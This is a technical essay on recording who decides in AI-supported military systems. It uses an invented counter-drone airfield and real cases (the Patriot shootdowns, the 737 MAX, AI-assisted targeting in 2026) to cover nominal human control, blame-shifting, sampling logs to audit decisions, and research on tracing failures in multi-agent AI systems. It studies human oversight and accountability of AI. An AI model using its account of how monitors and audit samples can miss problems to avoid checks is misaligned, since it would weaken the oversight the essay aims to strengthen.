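| Who holds the decision? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What does that holder see? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Who can stop it, and in what time? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Who set the rules beforehand? | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Who answers for it? | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

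STPA scores 2 on stopping because an analyst has to say when a command comes too late, which leads to a figure such as 75 seconds. The coded matrix can show who has a veto but not how long that person has to use it. The responsibility notation scores 2 on rules because earlier decisions, such as setting the threshold, appear in the diagram as events with their own actors.

For most projects, the best combination is probably the coded matrix with an STPA control structure. The matrix shows who holds a decision and who answers for it, and the control structure shows what the holder sees and how quickly someone must act. Neither fully shows who set the rules, so the architect still needs the register. To keep the work manageable, the architect can use the matrix for every decision and STPA only for those that could cause serious harm.

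The other approaches are useful for specific jobs:

- **4D/RCS:** The full architecture makes most sense before anyone has written the software, because it affects how the programs fit together. On an existing system, the architect can borrow authorised power and add a column to the register showing what each program may do without asking.
- **The responsibility notation:** The base could use this to rehearse an investigation into an imagined accident, with a lawyer to check the legal part.
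- **The oversight template:** This is a good way to find a missing post, such as someone to review the discarded tracks.

A small project could manage with the register and a one-page control structure for its most dangerous decision.

But no notation can settle who should have authority. McEver, in the same issue of *INSIGHT*, argues that architecture frameworks address the wrong level of the problem if an organisation hasn't first designed how it makes decisions. In his example, AI recommends the order of repairs for a fleet of vehicles or aircraft, and a manager can override it. When the AI's confidence falls below a set level, the manager switches from monitoring the recommendations to approving each one, and the organisation rehearses this switch. It also logs the overrides, because a pattern in them may show where the AI's assumptions no longer hold.

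At the airfield, the base commander should therefore settle who holds D1 and D2 before the architect draws another diagram.

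## Cases where the documented human role hid who was responsible

The airfield's weaknesses are invented, so they can't show whether written accounts of human roles mislead people in practice. Three real cases offer some evidence. US Patriot missile batteries fired on two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and the US military used AI to help select targets in Iran in 2026. In each case, a document or an official statement assigned people the final decision, or the last chance to correct a mistake, but software had already determined much of what they would see.

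No architecture-framework diagram appears to have played a part in any of these cases. The relevant documents were rules of engagement, a safety assessment and public statements. DoDAF 1.0 came out in August 2003, after the Patriot incidents, although its predecessor dated from 1996. The closest connection is a talk on "DoD Integrated Architectures" that a Pentagon official gave in December 2003 to the panel reviewing Patriot's performance. The cases show what people tend to leave out when they write down a human role, but they can't prove that better DoDAF views would have saved anyone.

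### Nominal control and the moral crumple zone

The phrase "human in the loop" describes only where a person sits in the process, so it can apply even when that person's control exists only on paper. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Department of Defense should stop judging AI by that phrase and ask how much control people keep over the process. In targeting, according to The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet*, someone could formally stay in the loop but in practice only validate what machines produce.

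One test for nominal control is whether a competent person in the same post, with the same screen and the same number of seconds, could have changed the outcome for a good reason rather than by a lucky guess.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what the machine did. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

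Nominal control describes a person's position before anything goes wrong, while a moral crumple zone describes where blame falls afterwards, so either can occur without the other. For example, an inquiry may excuse an operator who never had real control. Calling someone's treatment a moral crumple zone requires evidence that the person was blamed and had little control.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

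On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot battery's main task was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. Its rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, also allowed the crew to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, and left the decision to fire to the crew.

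The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge (IFF, "identification friend or foe") and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in line with their rules.

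On paper, the crew decided whether to fire, but the software had already determined that the object was a missile, which was the harder question. The airfield's classifier plays much the same role in D2. The Patriot computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

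The crew had little reason to delay. They believed a missile was about to hit them, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

They also had very little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

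The inquiry summary gives the minute only as a total. To work out how much of it was left for checking, as with the duty officer's 40 seconds, an investigator would also need to know how long a call through the relay took.

None of the published findings blames the crew. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In a written statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said that the incident had no single cause. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing codes and the routes planned for returning aircraft, and none of the eight was a misjudgment by the crew on the night.

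This is fair to the crew, but it doesn't establish who was responsible. Someone chose the broad criteria and someone approved them for use in Iraq, but the summary doesn't give either person's post. Accident boards often avoid assigning blame so that witnesses will speak freely, and a British board was in a poor position to judge American officers. Even so, the summary doesn't show who set the rules beforehand or who answers for the decision, which are two of the six questions.

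The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. Patriot batteries had fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew, after one aircraft appeared to be an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. A US pilot had also fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that operators learned to trust the software. It accepted that heavy missile attacks call for such a design, and the design worked against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

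But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, over 4,000 for every missile. The batteries fired on only two of these aircraft, or about one flight in 20,000. Because there were so few missiles, those two aircraft made up nearly a fifth of the 11 targets. Nobody could have known that proportion in the first days of the war, but planners could have predicted that friendly aircraft would far outnumber missiles, and warned crews that a missile symbol might well be wrong.

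The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and acknowledged that this would require changes to the software, displays and training. Without those changes, more involvement might have achieved little, because a second operator looking at the same symbol would also have seen a missile.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had written down what it expected of pilots, so investigators could compare its expectations with what happened. The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When either of two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

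Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would start again five seconds later. To disable MCAS, they had to move two cutout switches, and they then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reviewed Boeing's safety assessment after the crashes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, lists four of the assumptions behind it:

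- Pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Crews would follow the procedures they had learned by heart.

Boeing drew these assumptions from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance and used them for all its models. They also affected how much protection the design needed. Engineers rate a hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and worse ratings bring stricter safety requirements. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", partly because it expected the pilots to respond in time, in effect treating them as one of the aircraft's safety features.

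Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by reproducing only the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause, at the same rate and for the same time. It didn't simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a wrong sensor reading. On the real flights, a wrong reading also made the captain's control column shake and produced warnings that the speeds and altitudes shown on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The pilots had to find the cause among several alarms that the simulator test had left out.

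Three crews faced this situation.

| Flight | First automatic movement | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | 10 seconds | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | 10 seconds | Countered over 20 movements in about six minutes, but not the last few in full | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | 9 seconds | Countered two movements, then apparently used the cutout switches; near the end these no longer seem to have been at cutout | 157 people died |

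On the Ethiopian flight, the captain started correcting the first movement about 12 seconds after it began and about three seconds after it ended. It is hard to say whether that was "immediate", because the assumption as the NTSB quotes it gives no number of seconds. Without a number, someone could call almost any response immediate, so the assumption is harder to test than one that specified "within five seconds".

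Some early commentary blamed the pilots for not completing the right procedure, and anyone who read only the safety assessment might have agreed. The NTSB examined the assessment itself and concluded that Boeing's assumptions hadn't adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. In a statement, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had expected of pilots and how these crews behaved. He also said that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it is not a finding on whether they were at fault.

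The written assumptions did help investigators, who could show where they differed from the flight recorder data and trace them to FAA guidance that might also have affected other aircraft. Most of the NTSB's seven recommendations apply beyond the 737 MAX. If engineers had not written the assumptions down, investigators might have had to rely on interviews, and the pilots would have been easier to blame. Nobody recorded a reason for the airfield's threshold of 0.3, so investigators there would have nothing to compare with events.

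Writing the assumptions down did not prevent the crashes. The FAA had approved the hazard ratings that depended on them, and 346 people died before investigators compared the assumptions with what crews did. A sentence such as "the crew will follow the procedure" can also make the crew look at fault after an accident, because it reads like a duty they failed to perform. An architect who records an assumption about a person should therefore label it as an assumption and state who made it, how they tested it and what the test left out.

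### Who decides in AI-supported targeting

No public document on American targeting in 2026 is as detailed as Boeing's safety assessment. Officials have described the human role mainly in general statements. In a clip from Democracy Now!'s August 2026 broadcast *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that the critical distinction is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it.

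Cooper's statement could be true and an investigator could still learn very little from it. The airfield's duty officer also makes the final decision to jam, but only for the 20 tracks a day that reach the screen.

The published figures on speed don't show how much time people have for each decision. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said AI had helped send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes, but many people could have worked on different targets at once, and some targets may have been on file for years. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Whether that is enough depends on what they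 have to check, which the figures don't show.

Other armed forces face the same problem. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, reports that published Australian doctrine does not yet contain a standard for a commander with under 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an investigation published by the conflict-monitoring group Airwars with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, challenges the idea that a human decision at the end is enough. It follows a fictional attack in a war between two unnamed countries. The attack uses kinds of AI that Airwars says advanced militaries already have. Airwars divides it into its own six stages: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and damage assessment.

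In the story, a phone enters an area the military is watching, and software intercepts a text message and translates it. The translation includes the words "launching soon". The analyst can't read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. A scoring system then rates the phone's owner, Christo, at seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, and it classifies anyone who scores seven or more as a member. The analyst has only three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, skips some of the evidence and confirms it. The commanders quickly approve the next step.

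The analyst would have a D in the coded matrix for confirming the rating. But the most alarming evidence is a translation the analyst can't check, and someone had already decided that seven counts as hostile. Readers don't learn who made that decision, just as they don't learn who chose the airfield's 0.3. The story is therefore a good illustration of how one AI system's mistake can shape the next person's judgment. Because the attack is fictional, it can't show how often this happens or whether real analysts get three minutes.

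The investigation has also become associated with a claim that people control only two of six stages. Antipov (2026), in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("The human in the loop, only on paper"), an article on a Russian technology news site, traces the count to a recent book on American military AI, which Airwars cites. In "some operations", people took part directly in two stages and partly supervised another, while software handled the other three alone. In the article's headline, AI has four stages, including the partly supervised one.

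This count does not measure American targeting as a whole. It also gives every stage equal weight, although one person with independent evidence at the selection stage could have more control than several people who approve summaries at different stages. A list of what each person could refuse would be more useful to an investigator than the number of stages that include a person.

The US military does not appear to have replied publicly to the July investigation, though it did reply to an earlier inquiry by the same group. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, had helped identify targets for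 a wave of over 85 strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars interprets this as an admission that the military can't tell whether AI contributed to specific strikes. The spokesperson's statement is narrower, but it still suggests that nobody could match this strike to the software that might have proposed it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says they have not investigated the technology behind target selection.

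AI's role in an earlier attack did not become public for seven years. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat later said the men were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

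An entry reading "the ground commander decides" would have been correct for that attack, but it would not have led an investigator to ask why the commander was looking at the vehicle. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

### Testing both ideas on the cases

The term "nominal control" doesn't fit the cases neatly. The Patriot crew had the power and a little time to hold their fire, and the Tornado would probably have survived if they had. But they had no reason to, because everything in front of them indicated a missile. Their control was close to nominal if the test is whether a competent person could have changed the outcome for a good reason. Another minute without better information would have helped only if the software had corrected itself in that time.

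The 737 MAX pilots had more control than that. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight worked out that the aircraft was moving its own stabiliser, cut the power to it and landed. One success among three crews shows that the task was possible, but not that Boeing could count on it. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power too, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the control column. By then they had the right information but too little physical control to recover easily.

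The clearest testimony that human control can be nominal comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify people with apparent links to Hamas, and at one stage it listed 37,000 potential targets. An intelligence source quoted by Airwars claimed to have spent 20 seconds on each target and to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This is one person's first-hand account.

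The 20-second check was partly a staffing choice. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 1,850 hours, which ten analysts could do in under five working weeks. The extra time would help only if the analysts also had evidence that did not come from the same software.

It is unknown whether American officers had only nominal control in 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, went further, telling Democracy Now! that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice" because people under pressure approve what the software recommends. The experiments on automation bias support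 this concern, but their error rates varied too much to estimate the rate in a targeting cell. One of Khlaaf's own examples is a mistake that someone did catch, in which translation software turned an Arabic word for "payment" into "payload" and put people on a target list.

The 737 MAX best fits the moral crumple zone. The pilots were closest to the accident, and an existing document already included their correct response as part of the design. Blaming them would have protected both Boeing's safety assessment and the FAA guidance behind it. The NTSB compared their situation with that of the Air France 447 crew, one of Elish's examples, where French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly. The fit is only partial, because the blame did not stay with the 737 MAX pilots once investigators had examined the assumptions.

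The Patriot case doesn't include the kind of blame that the idea requires. The Tornado's navigator could easily have been blamed, because when an aircraft doesn't answer an IFF challenge, a crew member may have switched the IFF off. The RAF board considered this possibility and rejected it, since there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Without the evidence about the switches, the navigator, who was killed, might have been blamed for a wiring problem.

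In targeting, blame has sometimes moved in the opposite direction, from people to software. Baker (2026) writes in *Kill Chain* that American forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing between 175 and 180 people, most of them young girls. Baker argues that public attention then turned to whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had selected the school, although the targeting ran on Maven. However, Airwars reports that the Maven Smart System, the software that brings Maven's data together for its users, includes Claude. Khlaaf said in August that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in the strike.

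Asking whether an AI chose the target can distract from asking who approved the target list and who last checked what the building was. Khlaaf argues that AI systems often serve to "launder accountability". Elish's idea would need to be broadened to cover this, because here a machine absorbs the blame. Listing an accountable post in a register gives some protection against blame falling on whoever was nearest, and against an organisation answering that "the software did it".

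### What a better diagram could have changed

These cases involve three kinds of fault, and an architect can do more about some than others. The document may be wrong, it may be correct but omit how much time or what information the person had, or the failure may be one that no diagram would have shown.

| Case | The document or belief was wrong | It was right but left out time or information | No diagram would have shown it |
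|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Air-defence systems routinely share what they see | The crew may fire in self-defence | The power fault in one Tornado's IFF |
| 737 MAX | Pilots will recognise the problem easily and act immediately | Pilots can override MCAS | A false sensor reading on a particular flight |
| Targeting in 2026 | Nothing established | Humans make the final decision | Whether AI proposed a particular target |

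The Defense Science Board wrote that people tend to assume air-defence systems routinely exchange and match their information, when the links were "simply not there". An architecture diagram could easily have repeated this error. An OV-2 arrow from headquarters to a Patriot battery would correctly have shown a need for information, but a reader might have taken it for a working connection. Even an accurate diagram of a fully equipped battery would have been wrong for a crew whose communications equipment was still in transit, and only a diagram of that battery on that date would have helped.

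An architect can help most when a statement is true but incomplete. "The Patriot battery engages missiles in self-defence" would satisfy DoDAF, whose broad definition of a performer covers a crew and its computer together, but it hides how the work is divided between them. The five entries for a veto point show much more about that division.

| Entry | Patriot crew | 737 MAX pilots |
|---|---|---|
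| Post | The crew; the British summary doesn't specify which member | The pilots |
| Time available | About one minute | No figure, only "immediate action" |
| Information shown | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | A moving stabiliser among several other alerts |
| Action possible | Fire or hold fire | Reverse the movement or cut the power |
| If nobody acts | The battery apparently holds fire | The stabiliser stays nose-down while the reading is high |

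The last row shows that the pilots had a veto, whereas the Patriot crew apparently decided whether to fire, though the published accounts leave some doubt. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile and discusses what would have happened if they had delayed, which implies that it would not have been launched without them. The Defense Science Board's description of the protocol as "largely automatic" suggests otherwise, at least for some engagements. Two official summaries of the same weapon should not leave this unclear, and a table with a compulsory entry for "if nobody acts" would have forced someone to resolve it.

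For targeting, the same five entries would let an investigator check Cooper's statement. An armed force could fill them in without publishing them, so secrecy is a poor reason not to have them.

Documenting roles cannot prevent some failures. Nobody could have predicted from a diagram of roles that the IFF on one Tornado would lose power that night. The diagram could have shown that the crew might get no warning if it did, and the head of RAF Strike Command recommended changing the cockpit warning to cover every such failure. The people in charge already knew about the wider weakness of Mode 4, so another diagram would not have given them new information. The Defense Science Board had seen the weakness in many training exercises and remained "puzzled" that it never attracted enough support for a lasting repair.

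An accurate diagram of Maven could show that its software proposes targets to officers who then approve them, but not whether the software proposed the car beside which Al-Rawi died. Establishing that would require records from that night, if the system made them and someone kept them.

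## Checking the documents against the running system

The coded matrix records who or what should make each decision at the airfield, and the system's logs record what happened. An architect who compares the two regularly can find a false entry before an accident exposes it.

### Sampling decisions from the logs

To make the comparison, the architect:

1. picks a period when the software version and settings were the ones named on the matrix;
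2. draws a random sample of decisions for each row;
3. gives the log entries to a reviewer who hasn't seen the matrix;
4. asks the reviewer which post or program settled each decision;
5. compares the answers with the matrix and counts the mismatches.

Each row needs its own sample because some decisions are far more common than others. If the architect chose 100 of a typical day's tracks at random, only about two would have reached the duty officer. The planner recommends jamming about 600 times a month, so for D3 (starting the jammer) the architect can draw 100 cases from those recommendations. Someone might set the filter's threshold (D1) only once a year, so for that row it is better to read the whole history of settings changes.

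To work out what settled a case, the reviewer can ask who or what would have had to act differently to change the result. These are some possible findings for D3 when D5, the rule for automatic jamming, is not in force:

| What the log shows | Who or what settled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The duty officer approves after 32 seconds and the jammer starts | Duty officer | Match |
| The duty officer approves after two seconds | Duty officer | Match, but too fast to have read the summary |
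| The jammer starts without any approval | Planner | Mismatch |
| The approval comes from the supplier's maintenance account | Engineer | Mismatch |
| The entries around the approval are missing | Unknown | Unclear |

The reviewer should count unclear cases separately. If a sample of 100 has three mismatches and five unclear cases, its mismatch rate is between 3 and 8 per cent. The two-second approval agrees with the matrix, but the architect should list it separately as possible nominal control.

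If the reviewer finds no mismatches in 100 decisions, the true mismatch rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 100 decisions match is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is about 37 per cent for a true rate of 1 per cent, and just under 5 per cent for a true rate of 3 per cent. The architect can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit.

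| Decisions sampled, with no mismatch | Highest likely true rate (95% confidence) | Days of recommendations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 |

One mismatch in 100 raises the limit to 4.7 per cent, and two raise it to 6.2 per cent. If the true rate were 3 per cent, something other than the duty officer would settle about 18 cases a month. The base commander has to judge whether that is acceptable.

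The calculation assumes a random sample, but mismatches may be concentrated on busy nights. If a tenth of recommendations come on busy nights and the planner decides a fifth of those by itself, the overall rate is 2 per cent, and a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of missing the problem. A sample of 100 taken only from busy nights would almost certainly find it.

Logs also have gaps that a larger sample can't fill. They identify accounts, so two officers who share a login look like one person. The reviewer should therefore compare the entries with the duty roster. Legal duties to keep logs generally don't cover who decided, so the base may need to ask the supplier for logs that record this. A veto that nobody has used leaves no entry, so the base can check it only by trying it in an exercise.

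### An experiment with data-flow diagrams

Checking the documents is worth the time only if people work better with accurate ones. Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested this with 24 master's students in Hamburg (*How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, 2024). The experiment's data-flow diagrams were much like SV-4.

In two sessions a week apart, each student answered six questions about the security of an application made of many small programs. In one session they had only the code and a short description, and in the other they also had a diagram whose items linked to the corresponding lines of code. Half the students had the diagram in the first week and half in the second, with a different application each week.

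The students scored 6.75 out of 9 on average with the diagram and 4.79 without it, and took about the same time either way. If diagrams made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one such experiment in 400. The students improved most at finding which other programs a given program sent data to. Their average score on that question doubled from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2.

The students also had to cite the code that proved each answer. They scored 2.71 out of 9 on this with the diagram and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those who had the diagram, students who used the links for more than half the questions scored about four times as high as the others. Students chose whether to use the links, so those who did may just have been more careful. Still, an investigator has to prove who decided, so each D in the coded matrix should link to the log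 entries or settings that support it.

A program had extracted the diagrams from the code, so they were up to date, and the experiment can't show how much a stale diagram misleads people. Schneider and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Scanniello and others in which diagrams didn't help. Those diagrams came from the start of a project and had little connection to the code. An OV-5b that an architect draws from doctrine, before the software exists, could have the same weakness.

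### The Pentagon's business architecture

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has followed one large defence architecture for over 20 years. This is the Department of Defense's business enterprise architecture, which covers work such as finance, personnel and logistics. The department describes it as a blueprint for changing how that work is done.

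Congress wanted a well-defined version of the architecture by 30 September 2005. In July of that year, a GAO report referred to "long-standing weaknesses" in developing it. In November, another GAO report with the same main title, *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2005), reported important progress but much remaining work. By April 2015, according to GAO, the department had fully implemented one of three recommendations on the architecture and partly implemented the other two. In 2025, GAO reported that the department was still modernising the architecture.

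GAO's *DOD Systems Modernization* (January 2026) still lists using the architecture to find duplicate systems as something the department should do. GAO noted in 2023 that business systems must comply with the architecture, among other requirements, to get initial approval and annual certification. The department has evidently required compliance for years without using the architecture for one of its main purposes.

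Most of the 2026 report is about MyTravel, a travel-booking system that the department made compulsory for some of its organisations in October 2022 and abandoned in May 2023. Two of the four main causes GAO identified were that the department had no central leader with authority over the change and that it didn't consistently involve key users in gathering and tracking requirements. GAO also found that department-wide guidance on modernising business systems fell short on 11 of 23 good practices and legal requirements.

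These reviews mainly concern management, so they don't show what proportion of the architecture's diagrams were out of date. The architecture also covers thousands of systems, which makes it much harder to maintain than one airfield's register. The Department of War is still trying to maintain it, and its *DoW Business Enterprise Architecture Guidebook* (version 1.0, April 2026) warns that systems without a shared structure drift towards fragmentation and duplication. The airfield's register would probably stay current longer if someone used it regularly, for example in a monthly log check.

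### When AI agents choose their own steps

At present, one SV-4 diagram applies to every track at the airfield. If the supplier replaced the planner with an AI agent that chooses its own tools, the agent could request a camera image, check the list of authorised flights, ask for a new classifier score, look up the weather or message the control tower. Even if it used each tool at most once, its tool calls could follow 326 sequences, including the one with no calls.

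Drawing 326 diagrams is impractical, but the architect can still draw the permitted routes. SV-4 can show which tools the agent may use, and OV-6a can contain rules about their order, such as "check the authorised flights before recommending jamming". Each run then needs a record of the route the agent took. A computer can check every run against the rules, so the only reason for people to sample runs is to find out who or what settled the decision.

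A run can follow all the rules and still go wrong. Suppose the agent analyses a blurred image of a hostile drone and marks the track "watch". The rule about authorised flights applies only to jamming, so the agent has broken no rule, and the duty officer never sees the track. A sharper image might have changed the outcome, but the agent didn't request one. So the record should also list the tools the agent could have used but didn't.

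The wording of the permitted routes also matters if the agent reads them as a plan. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what a record needs to contain. They collected 220 failed runs from three AI agent systems and recorded each agent's inputs, outputs and tool use. They also kept the agents' instructions, the design documentation and the code. They then asked an AI model to find the agent and the step that caused each failure.

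| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| No instructions, design documentation or code | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The drop from 30 to 23 per cent is some of the most direct evidence that design documents help people or programs trace a failure. But the test also removed the agents' instructions and the code, so it can't show how much the documents alone contributed.

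### Finding which agent caused a failure

Much of this research uses Who&When, a dataset introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent AI systems. For each failure, the dataset identifies the agent responsible and the "decisive" step, the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

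Three experts spent over 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, identifying the agent and step responsible, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first judgments. The best automatic methods did much worse. A model given the whole log at once identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, and a model given the log one step at a time identified the right step in 14.2 per cent.

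Methods from late 2026 are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces how an error spread. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result through the handovers between agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It doesn't need the correct answer to the original task, which investigators of a real failure may not have.

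| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When, average of its two groups | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, without the correct answers | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, with the correct answers | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, using GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

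Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step in nearly half the cases, and long runs are much harder. Simply asking a leading model works well for naming the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 per cent of the longer Who&When runs tested, but the right step in only 35.7 per cent. These percentages suggest a test of about 28 runs, so one more success would have raised either figure by nearly four points.

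Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain information about the failure that does not appear in their answers. On shorter runs, one model gave the right step at most 14.3 per cent of the time, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found it 47.6 per cent of the time.

Failure-tracing software scores much higher on planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers each made by adding one error to a successful run. This makes the cause certain but apparently also easier to find. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the right step in 90.9 per cent of the planted failures they tested and 27.1 per cent of natural ones. Part of the gap comes from length, since the planted runs averaged about six records and the natural ones 27 steps. A base that tests its software with planted errors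 should expect worse results after a real accident.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the cause. Suppose the classifier mistakes a balloon for a drone and the duty officer approves jamming. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the classifier's. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if it was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake and could still have done so. Under their rule, the blame could shift to the officer if a matrix lists the officer as the check. The entries beside the veto point would then matter because they show whether the officer had the time and information to notice the balloon.

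*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that models do well when they can offer more than one. Several explanations suit an investigation better than a single name. The software could give investigators a shortlist of steps to read first. The "agent" in this research is usually a program, so they would still need the register to find out who authorised it to act.

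### Events that should trigger a revision

By the time a mismatch appears in the logs, the documents are already wrong. The base can often act sooner by deciding in advance which changes to the system require revising the documents. Five kinds of change are important enough to check every time.

| Event | Example at the airfield | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier retrains the classifier | Whether 0.3 and 0.9 still mean the same thing; the error rates in SV-6 |
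| Changed threshold | The filter's threshold rises to 0.4 | Who approved it; how many drones the filter now drops |
| New data source | The base adds microphones | The flows in SV-4; what the duty officer can see |
| Change of staffing | One officer covers two consoles at night | The time available at each veto point |
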